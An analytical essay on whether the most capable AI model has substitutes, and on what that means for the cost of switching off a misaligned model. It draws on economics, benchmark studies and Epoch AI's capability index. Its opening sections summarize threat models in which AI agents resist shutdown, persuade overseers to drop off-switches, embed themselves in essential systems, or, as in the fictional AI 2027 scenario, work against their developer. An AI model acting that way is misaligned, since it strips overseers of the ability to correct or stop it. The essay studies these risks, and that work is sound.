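# Does the Most Capable AI Model Have a Substitute? Frontier Leads and How Long They Last

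## Why it matters whether the best AI model can be replaced

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The company that develops the model sets these numbers by training it on huge amounts of text, code and images. The model can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People often speak of such models as interchangeable. Whether this is true of the most capable model of the day matters for AI safety, because it bears on whether anyone would be willing to switch that model off if it turned out to be dangerous.

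A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of general capability reached at a given date. In December 2026 the term fits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger versions of Google's Gemini 4. Which of them ranks first depends on the measure. The usual measure is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with answers that can be scored. A single benchmark no longer separates models once they get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level on the ECI in late November 2026, and the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race". The order was quite different that month on Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.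 *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that three versions of Gemini 4 took the first three places there and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, but cautions that the votes reflect what users like, not what models can do.

These are all *closed* models, meaning the developer keeps the parameters on servers it controls and sells access. Other developers publish the parameters of their models, called *open-weight* models, so anyone can download and run them. Well-known open-weight families include DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM from China and Mistral from France. The difference matters for shutdown because a developer can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copies.

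Developers also hold back finished or nearly finished models. The *public frontier* is the best model outsiders can use, and the *internal frontier* is the best model any developer has, released or not. The internal frontier can be some way ahead of the public one. OpenAI's chart of its progress, which Parekh redrew, includes an unreleased model ahead of everything the company sells.

### A model that nobody dares to switch off

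A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Writers on AI risk have long expected trouble with the obvious remedy, turning it off. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that making sure nobody can turn it off is likely to help an AI system achieve whatever unintended aim it has. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already argued in *What failure looks like* that training, like competitive economies and ecosystems, can give rise to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence.

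*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) tells an openly speculative story about how AI agents could become indispensable. In it, companies hand more and more decisions to AI agents because competitors that do so are winning. Agents that keep themselves running can go on pursuing their goals, so self-preserving behavior spreads. Some agents persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability. The savviest "enmesh themselves in essential functions", such as power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives, which makes them harder to deactivate.

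The same outcome can come about without any scheming by the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "self-reinforcing dependence" in which AI sets the pace of an operation and people need more AI to keep up, until shutting it off would carry immense costs, as shutting off a power grid would. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes people who see that they should take a system offline but still won't do it. They may need its revenue or run a critical service on it. Powerful investors may want it kept on, or the people in charge may have staked their reputations on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an organization can keep full legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it ever harder to intervene because it "lacks a workable alternative".

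The lack of a substitute for the best AI model counts as a safety problem even under a strict definition of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Regaining control can become extremely costly when the model has no substitute.

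The most detailed account of people keeping a particular model is a fictional scenario, AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project. In it, a company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to its predecessor, Agent-3. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A joint company and government committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 also has an ending in which OpenBrain shuts the model down, so the vote is an illustration of how the decision could go wrong, not a prediction.

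### The objection: rivals sell nearly the same thing

Apart from AI 2027, most of this writing concerns dependence on AI in general. A society that cannot do without AI might still manage well without one company's AI, just as a household can change its electricity supplier even though society depends on the power grid.

The objection builds on that distinction, and its evidence comes from business writing. *Commoditization* is the process by which rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price. Fortune (2025) reported the technology analyst Benedict Evans's view that GPT, Claude and Gemini have already become "commodities", since anyone with enough capital can now build a competing model. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (2026), the industry analyst Josh Bersin compared AI to the database market of the 1990s, pointing to the several frontier developers and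 the free open models beside them. Bersin added that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, cited a price cut of more than 80 percent on one OpenAI model and a falling share of usage for frontier models. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) traces the critics' slogan to the claim in a Google memo of April 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors.

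Changing models can also be quick. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models and takes under five minutes to set up. According to the paper, customers are seriously locked in only if a single provider has custom-trained a model for them, and few customers have such a model.

This work is about profits and prices, but it also has an implication for shutting down a misaligned model. If customers can move to a competitor within days, an order to take the model offline disrupts them little, and no one depends on keeping it running.

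Five minutes may understate the time needed to switch, though, because it covers only connecting to another model, not checking that a payments system or a hospital's records still work properly afterwards. *Switching cost* means the time and money needed to move to another model, even an equally capable one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives reason to think it can be high, because once an AI system is part of hiring, logistics or policing, organizations start to depend on it and it no longer functions as a replaceable tool. The objection still holds where organizations can keep their software and exchange only the model underneath, but it is much weaker where they have spent years building procedures around one model's quirks.

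### The reply, in four premises

The reply is that the objection holds for most of the market but not for the top. Analysts at Deutsche Bank came close to making this argument in a June 2026 report, summarized by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *前沿模型”溢价类似“奢侈品包包”！德银：这可能导致市场重估AI* (2026). They estimated that cheap open-weight models handle about 90 percent of everyday tasks almost as well as a frontier model, at roughly 1.5 percent of the cost, and compared the frontier premium to the price of a luxury handbag. But they also found that frontier models have a substantial advantage on the hardest reasoning and on agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out on its own. They expect today's frontier models to become commodities as stronger ones appear, leaving a gap between "best available" and "good enough".

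A similar figure from the technology press measures capability, whereas Deutsche Bank counted tasks. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, put mid-tier models at 90 percent of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. A model with 90 percent of the capability may do 90 percent of a job or fail it outright. Neither figure shows what happens on the remaining tasks, and the reply is only about those tasks.

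To turn this into a reason for fearing an indispensable model, someone has to defend four premises:

1. One developer leads by a wide margin on high-value tasks.
2. Weaker models cannot do those tasks at any reasonable cost.
3. The lead outlasts the period in which people would decide on a shutdown.
4. The loss is large enough to sway whoever decides.

All four have to hold at once, for the same tasks and at the same date.

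Premise 1 is about the *capability gap*, the difference in measured performance between two models at one date. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI counts against it, at least for general capability at the public frontier. A model could still have a wide lead in one field, because, according to Epoch AI, a highly specialized model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its domain. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the benchmarks. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the gap in scores. Unreleased models may also have a larger lead. Few people outside the developer depend on an unreleased model, so few people would miss it, but they include the people who would have to make the decision.

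Premise 2 depends on what counts as a *substitute*, which here means an available alternative that does the same task to the required standard at an acceptable cost. A substitute could be a rival model, a cheaper model that makes many attempts, a weaker model with human experts checking its work, or in some cases the experts alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make an interruption less damaging. All of these have to exist before the emergency, so premise 2 becomes more plausible as organizations lay off their human experts.

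Two lengths of time matter for premise 3. *Lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. *Tenure* is the time a model or developer stays in first place on a given measure. Tenure can be long even when lag is short, if the leader keeps improving and the followers stay close behind. Both need to be compared with the time people take to make a decision. In AI 2027, the alarming memo circulates in September and the committee votes in October. The competitor is two months behind, so the leader is still ahead at the vote. If an inquiry took a year, the model in question would probably have been overtaken by the time it finished.

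For premise 4, the answer depends heavily on who decides, which is a real difficulty for the business argument. A close competitor helps customers because they can switch to it. It makes a shutdown worse for the developer, because customers leave and may not come back. For a government racing another country, that country's model is not a substitute. This is the argument in AI 2027, where the main reason for keeping Agent-4 on is that the Chinese laboratory is close behind.

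A later scenario produced with the same group, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that start the year only one month behind. This time the President orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4 and lets a competitor's model keep running under strict controls. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen copy of Agent-4 also freezes it, partly because its own model is now nearly as capable. The new scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent government, so the different outcome cannot be attributed to the substitutes alone. Still, people who work on these questions professionally evidently find it natural that a leading model is easier to switch off when a good substitute is available.

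### What switching off would cost

The dispute fits into one expression:

**cost of switching off = (value of the best model − value of the next best) × duration of the lead + switching cost**

*Value* here is what a model's work is worth over a fixed period, such as a week, to the person or body that decides. The *next best* is the best alternative they could actually use. For a bank it may be a competitor's model. For OpenBrain's committee it was Agent-3. Subtracting it matters because a shutdown takes away only what nothing else can do, though people tend to picture losing everything the model does. The *duration of the lead* runs from the day of the shutdown to the day an equally good model becomes available, so people lose less by giving up a model near the end of its lead than by giving up a new one. They pay the switching cost once, however long the lead lasts.

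If the objection is right, the bracketed term is close to zero and only the switching cost remains. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the term is large, and premise 3 implies that the duration is long enough for this to matter. Premise 4 also depends on the harm that the decider expects from leaving the model on, which is not in the expression. A careful decider would multiply that harm by the probability that the model is misaligned, and switch it off if the result exceeded the cost of switching it off. In AI 2027, the disagreement is mostly about that probability. When the evidence of misalignment is weak, even a moderate cost can be enough to keep a model running.

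The expression is a simplification that can overstate or understate the loss. It treats the gap as constant, but followers usually close it gradually, so it will tend to overstate the loss for ordinary commercial work. Adding up the shrinking gap week by week would be more accurate. In a contest, the expression can badly understate the loss, because if an opponent gains a decisive advantage during the weeks without the best model, the damage continues after a substitute arrives.

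## What makes one model a substitute for another

Whether one model can replace another depends on the task. A lawyer might use the same model to tidy up an email and to look for the flaw in a forty-page contract. Almost any model on the market can tidy up the email, but perhaps only one can find the flaw. Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore have substitutes for some uses and not for others, and anyone deciding whether to switch it off would have to look at what people use it for.

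### Graded, threshold and rivalrous tasks

On a *graded task*, a slightly worse answer is worth slightly less. For example, if a weaker model summarizes a meeting and misses one point in ten, the reader still gets most of the benefit.

A *threshold task* is one where a model's output has no value unless the model reaches a minimum level of capability. For example, a mathematical proof with a gap does not prove its theorem, and a software fix is useless if the program still crashes.

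A *rivalrous task* is one whose value depends on doing it better than an opponent. A model that spots mispriced shares makes money only if it spots them before other traders' models do. A year later, the same model may earn nothing because other traders have better ones.

When the gap between two models is small, the weaker one therefore does slightly worse on a graded task. On a threshold task, the gap matters only if the threshold lies between the two models, in which case only the stronger one succeeds. On a rivalrous task, the stronger model can win every contest, but the gap may hardly matter if luck plays a large part.

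Whether a task is graded or threshold also depends on who uses the answer. A draft contract is a graded task for a lawyer who will rewrite it and a threshold task for someone who will sign it unread. Benchmarks can treat the same task either way. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. By default it grades the legal and financial tasks all-or-nothing, as threshold tasks, but it also includes a ranking that gives partial credit. On the main ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 19.3 percent, Fable 5.2 scores 16.4 percent, and the best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 10.9 percent. Astra and Fable's true lead over Gemini may be larger, because safety filters stop them from attempting some of the tasks.

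Kan and colleagues also write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. This is consistent with the wide gaps in their ranking, because they picked fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate.

### What buyers will pay for quality

The economist Schmutzler explains that under *horizontal differentiation*, two products both find buyers at equal prices, as chocolate and vanilla ice cream do. Under *vertical differentiation*, everyone prefers the same product at equal prices. AI models show some of both. People disagree about which model writes the most pleasant prose, but nobody prefers a model because its proofs have gaps.

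*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) gives the classic account of vertical differentiation. In its model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose their product's quality, then set prices. Buyers agree on which product is best but differ in income, and each buys at most one unit. A buyer with income *t* who pays price *p* for a product of quality *u* gets satisfaction *u* × (*t* − *p*). Because quality multiplies the money left over, richer buyers will pay more for higher quality.

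In the purest form of commoditization, two firms sell products of the same quality, and each undercuts the other until the price falls to the cost of production, which the economic model sets at zero. If one product is better, both firms can make a profit, and the firm with the better product makes more.

Suppose, for example, that incomes are spread evenly from $10 to $30, and that quality is 1 for going without, 2 for the weaker product and 4 for the better one. Shaked and Sutton's equations then give prices of about $3.33 for the weaker product and $8.33 for the better one. Buyers with incomes below $13.33 choose the weaker product, and the other five sixths choose the better one. The richest buyer would still choose the better product at any price up to $16.67, twice what it costs. Price is therefore a poor guide to what the keenest buyers would lose if the better product disappeared.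 The business argument that models have become commodities relies heavily on prices, which mostly reflect competition for customers who would readily buy either product.

Another result of the economic model is relevant to free open-weight models. When incomes do not differ too much, competition between the good products can push their prices so low that even the poorest buyer would rather pay for one of them than take a much worse product for free. AI markets differ from this because running a model costs money and a customer can send each task to a different model. For AI, it makes more sense to read "income" as the amount at stake in a task. A company with $10 million at stake will not use a model that is likely to give a wrong answer just to save $50.

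### One weak step can ruin the product

A small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results when a job has many steps. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from those seals and models production as a series of tasks. Each worker has a skill *q*, the average share of the product's value that survives their step. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of doing the step perfectly and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together.

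An AI agent's errors compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes correctly about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes correctly about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). With fifty steps, those success rates fall to about 8 percent and roughly 1 in 70,000.

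Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one production chain, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot do the job of one good one. The economist Sherwin Rosen had earlier explained the incomes of superstars with a similar assumption, which the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* summarizes as lesser talent being a poor substitute for greater talent. This assumption often fails for AI, because a model can try again at little cost and a computer can sometimes check the result.

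How much a second try helps depends on when the work is checked. If a reliable checker examines every step of the ten-step task and the 80 percent model can retry each failed step once, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and the whole task about 66 percent. That is a higher rate than the stronger model achieves without checks, and it takes no more than 12 step attempts on average. If the checker can examine only the finished product, the weaker model has to start over after each failure and needs about eight complete runs to reach a 60 percent chance of success.

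Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can spot a defective item before spending more effort on it. The most skilled workers end up at the late stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. An organization could similarly reserve its best model for the late stages and use cheaper models for the rest, but it would still need the best model, even though it would use it less.

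### Making up for a weaker model with more attempts

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 50 percent of attempts at some task and costs $10 per attempt. A weak model succeeds on 5 percent and costs $1. Suppose also that a free and perfectly reliable checker will recognize a correct answer. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

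where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. The weak model needs 14 attempts to pass 50 percent. They cost $14, or 1.4 times as much as one attempt by the strong model. Someone who runs them one at a time and stops at the first success pays only about $10 on average. At this price the weak model is a perfectly good substitute, provided the user can wait.

The bargain disappears quickly as the success rate falls:

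| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts needed for a 50% chance | Cost at $1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | $14 |
| 1% | 69 | $69 |
| 0.1% | 693 | $693 |
| 0% | no number is enough | – |

Assuming that attempts are independent usually overstates how much repeated attempts help the weak model. A model with a 5 percent average success rate could be one that solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest. Fourteen attempts would then raise its success rate to about 10 percent, and more attempts would not raise it any further.

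In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured how far real models fall short of independence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, solved 128 competition mathematics problems on 27 percent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts, however, it produced at least one correct answer to 98 percent of the problems.

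A correct answer is useful only if someone can find it among the wrong ones. Without a checker, the usual method is to submit the most common answer. On the same problems, this method never got much above 43 percent, because it misses correct answers that appear only once in a thousand attempts.

An unreliable checker also limits the weak model's success rate, however many attempts it makes. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through 10 percent of wrong ones, and the user picks at random among the answers it accepts. Out of 100 attempts, the weak model produces 5 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, of which 9.5 get through on average. The user therefore ends up with a correct answer at most 34 percent of the time. With the same checker, the strong model can reach 91 percent. For the weak model to reach 50 percent, the checker could let through no more than about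 1 wrong answer in 19. So a weak model needs a better checker than a strong one does, which is a problem if the task is hard to check.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed eight AI models' verdicts on mathematics answers and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the models. Nine judgments per answer were no better than one in mathematics, but on graduate-level science questions they raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar also found an advantage for weaker models, whose wrong answers are easier to catch. On a set of programming problems, about 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

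Asking a model to criticize its own work is also unreliable, at least for small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that two well-known self-correction methods did worse than repeated attempts at equal cost. When a model acting as checker overruled the majority vote, it was usually wrong. This was true even of the largest model tested, although it overruled the vote on only 8 of 150 grade-school mathematics questions. Models trained as checkers do better.

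The best evidence that repeated attempts can substitute for a more capable model comes from software repair. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on 500 real programming problems. A single attempt solved 67.0 percent of them. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0 percent. The system then used other AI calls to critique the eight candidates and compare them in pairs, without access to the hidden tests that determine the score. The chosen candidate was correct for 76.4 percent of problems. This equals the reported score of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. Both cost roughly a dollar per problem, although the cost comparison was not controlled.

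Increasing the number of attempts from eight to sixteen raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt only slightly, to 79.2 percent. In 89 percent of the failures that remained with eight attempts, none of the attempts was correct, so a better checker could not have helped. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call tasks that a model has no chance of solving its "blind spots". Opus 4.5 was also an older model by then, and GPT-5.4 nano started from a success rate of 67 percent, far above the 5 percent in the example. The experiment shows that a cheap model can catch up with a large one on work it can mostly do already, but not that it can do so on threshold tasks at the edge of what any model can do.

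### Better software and human help

Models are usually used with other software. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes "agent harnesses" such as Codex and Claude Code, programs that break large projects into a series of tasks a model can handle. A good harness can also run tests after each step, which in the ten-step example was enough for the weaker model to outperform the stronger one. Better information also helps. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the AI judges see the surrounding code, the share of problems solved by another small model rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent, with no change to its attempts.

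Until recently developers had little reason to invest in the software around a model, because the next model would fix most of their problems at the same price or less. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), says Fable changed that because it was "incredible" but so expensive that Opus and several other companies' models were good enough for most code. Developers began to think about which model to use for which work. A high price for the best model thus gives its customers a reason to build software that would let them do without it. But the stronger model can use better software too, so the gap closes only if the software helps the weaker model more, for instance by supplying a plan that the stronger model would have worked out anyway.

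People can make up for a weaker model by checking its answers, correcting them or doing the job themselves. Checking is expensive if the model is often wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example a person has to review every answer, at $10 per review whichever model wrote it. One attempt by the strong model then costs $20 with its review, and 14 attempts by the weak one cost $154, so the weak model's low price no longer matters much. Human help works much better on graded tasks, where one person can repair a mostly correct draft.

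On rivalrous tasks, all of these remedies are less effective because the opponent can also buy more attempts, write better software and hire reviewers, and may have the better model as well. If a remedy takes time, the user can lose the contest even if it eventually produces an equally good answer.

### Combinations of models

A different approach is to combine several models. In June 2026 the model marketplace OpenRouter introduced a product called Fusion. It sends a question to a panel of models, has another model compare their answers, and then writes a new answer based on the comparison. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, tested it on 100 web research tasks. These are some of the scores:

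| Model or panel | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 used twice | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

The second row matters most for substitution because its panel beat Fable 5 without including Fable 5. The panel of three cheaper models came close to Fable 5 at half the cost, but it relied on Opus 4.8 to combine the answers.

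In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Trask concludes from these results that no single model will ever again be the most capable AI system available. Trask argues that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone combines their answers with suitable weights. If a company releases a stronger model, others can add it to the combination, which then becomes stronger still.

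Combining several models may not substitute for a more capable one, because models often fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2 percent, about two and a half times as many as predicted by the usual measure of how similar their errors are. A system that chooses among the models' answers cannot get those problems right. It is also hard to choose well when some of the models are right. In a smaller pool of 15 models, a perfect chooser would have scored 96.7 percent, against 92.3 percent for the best single model, but the automatic choosers that Chen built captured almost none of that gain. Iyengar found the same pattern of shared failures in software repair, where all 175 AI systems failed on the same 26 of 500 problems.

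Chen's limit does not strictly apply to Fusion, which writes a new answer instead of choosing an existing one, so the web research result could be real. It still may not carry over to other work, because web search suits a panel well, since two searches turn up more sources than one. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points from working with a second copy of itself, so differences between models' mistakes cannot fully explain Fusion's gains. Thomas gives no score for Fable 5 paired with itself, which would have been the fairest comparison. Thomas says that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable, and that the test contained none of the long tasks at which Fable is best.

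The best model may not have a substitute even if Trask is right that combinations always win. Trask expects the winning combination to absorb each new leading model, and a shutdown would remove that model from the combination too. In a coding test by LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, a panel of Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved 14 of 21 tasks, while Fable 5 alone solved 9. But Fable 5 accounted for 77 percent of the panel's cost, and customers spent more on it there than when they used it alone. The other models were *complements* to Fable 5, meaning products that make it more useful, and the result doesn't show how the panel would have done without it. To count as a substitute, a panel without the leader has to match the leader on the particular task, as Fusion did for web research.

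### Going back to the previous model

The easiest replacement for a model is often the same developer's previous one, which arguments about substitutes tend to overlook because they usually concern competitors. Customers have already tested their software with the older model, the contract is in place, and people know its faults. In the AI 2027 scenario, the safety team proposes returning to the previous model, Agent-3.

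In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, but its other models stayed available. *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls* (Park, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1, so customers spent almost three weeks on older models or competitors' models. The order came so soon after launch that few customers could have built much around Fable 5. Switching to another model would have been much harder after a year.

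How much they lost again depended on the task. For web research, Thomas's scores suggest that running Opus 4.8 twice and combining the answers would have made up the whole difference, but for the longest tasks there may have been no way to make it up. On the professional tasks that Kan and colleagues tested in November, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 percent and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 12 percent, so a customer who went back to Opus 5.5 would have completed roughly a quarter fewer tasks. A customer who could move to GPT-6.2 Astra might have lost nothing.

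The previous model cannot replace the new one in some of the cases that matter most for safety. If a flaw in the developer's training methods made the new model misaligned, the old model may have the same flaw in a milder form. If the dispute is with the developer, as it was when the US military tried to replace Claude, the developer's older models have to be replaced too. A developer that has retired the old model and reassigned its computers to the new one also cannot restore the old one quickly.

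## How leads are measured and how long they have lasted

When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June 2026, the best remaining public model scored less than one point lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Customers who needed general capability and could switch to OpenAI lost very little. Losing access to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 would have mattered more, because it was released six points ahead of any other public model and led for three months. The way Epoch AI builds the index determines what a point means and how confidently models can be ranked.

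### From benchmark scores to one number

Models released years apart are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. To compare them, Epoch AI uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched-out S, links them:

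**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. A much more capable model scores close to 100 percent and a much less capable one close to zero. The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

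| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The curve also converts a benchmark score into an ECI estimate. A model that scores 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI gets an estimate of about 150 from each. Near the middle of the range, one ECI point corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI.

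Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from every recorded score, which is possible because different models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. If models that do well elsewhere fail a particular benchmark, the software assigns that benchmark a high difficulty. The software does not use a model's release date, developer or training cost. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify, because a score near 0 or 100 percent reveals little about the model's capability.

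The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Those differences can be roughly translated into task length using a measure from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of that length. If this still holds, a constant gap in points means a growing gap in hours as models improve. For example, a model with a five-point lead might handle four-hour tasks when its rival handles two-hour tasks, and later handle forty-hour tasks when its rival handles twenty-hour tasks.

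Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that describing a model's capabilities with a single number is "over-simplified". This matters a good deal for substitution, because whether one model can replace another depends on the task.

### How certain the scores are

Every ECI score comes with a range, except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes. Until November 2026, Epoch AI produced the ranges by refitting the index to hundreds of resampled versions of the data. It now uses a Bayesian model. According to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The new range is a 90 percent *credible interval*, meaning that, given the data and the Bayesian model's assumptions, there is a 90 percent probability that the true value lies inside it. It describes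 an AI model's position relative to the two fixed scores. It does not cover the risk that a developer tuned its model to the tests, or that the tests leave out the work somebody cares about.

One model can be reliably ahead of another even when their intervals overlap, though people often treat such models as tied. If Epoch AI misjudges how hard a benchmark is, the error moves both models' scores in the same direction and may leave the difference between them almost unchanged. The Bayesian version can estimate that difference directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent, and the probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99 percent. Astra had scored three points above Fable 5.1 in October. A three-point gap can therefore be quite reliable, but when the gap is a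 few tenths of a point, either model is almost equally likely to be the more capable one.

The leading models are harder to measure than others because they score at or near the maximum on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100 percent on one benchmark and 99.9 percent on another. Epoch AI's Bayesian statistical model cannot process a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI first lowers it to 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that score puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points if Epoch AI had set the limit at 99 percent. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still affects the results.

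A model's score also depends on how testers run the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark organization's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The best argument for using an index is that combining dozens of benchmarks limits how much any one of them can distort the result.

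### Gap, lag and tenure

The same lead can look very different when measured by capability gap, lag or tenure. For example, on October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a gap of three points. The lag was about six weeks, because Fable 5.1, which also scored 166, was available by September 3 and Argon reached the public on October 13. Google's tenure was zero because Argon never led.

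People convert gaps in points into months because a statement such as "Google is six months behind" is easier to grasp. They divide the gap by the rate at which the best score is rising, so the result depends heavily on which rate they choose. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. A later Epoch AI analysis found a rate of 14 points a year for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and 6 for other models. The highest rate, about 29 points a year since October 2025, comes from METR's work inside Anthropic, as summarized by the educational website Globaia. That rate is for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the index.

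A gap of 8 points could therefore mean anything from three months to well over a year:

| Trend | Points a year | Time equal to 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 16 months |
| Best models before April 2024 | 8 | 12 months |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 7 months |
| Best models since April 2024 | 15 | 6 months |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, since October 2025 | 29 | 3 months |

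Comparing release dates avoids having to choose a trend but can give yet another answer. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 with a score of 174, 8 points above Gemini 4 Argon. At 15 points a year, Argon was more than six months behind. But the leading developers had reached Argon's level only about two months earlier, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The two methods give different results because the frontier had just jumped, and a trend line spreads a jump over the surrounding months. The results also differ in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart date an 11-point gap at six to seven months, while a rate of 15 points a year would make it almost nine.

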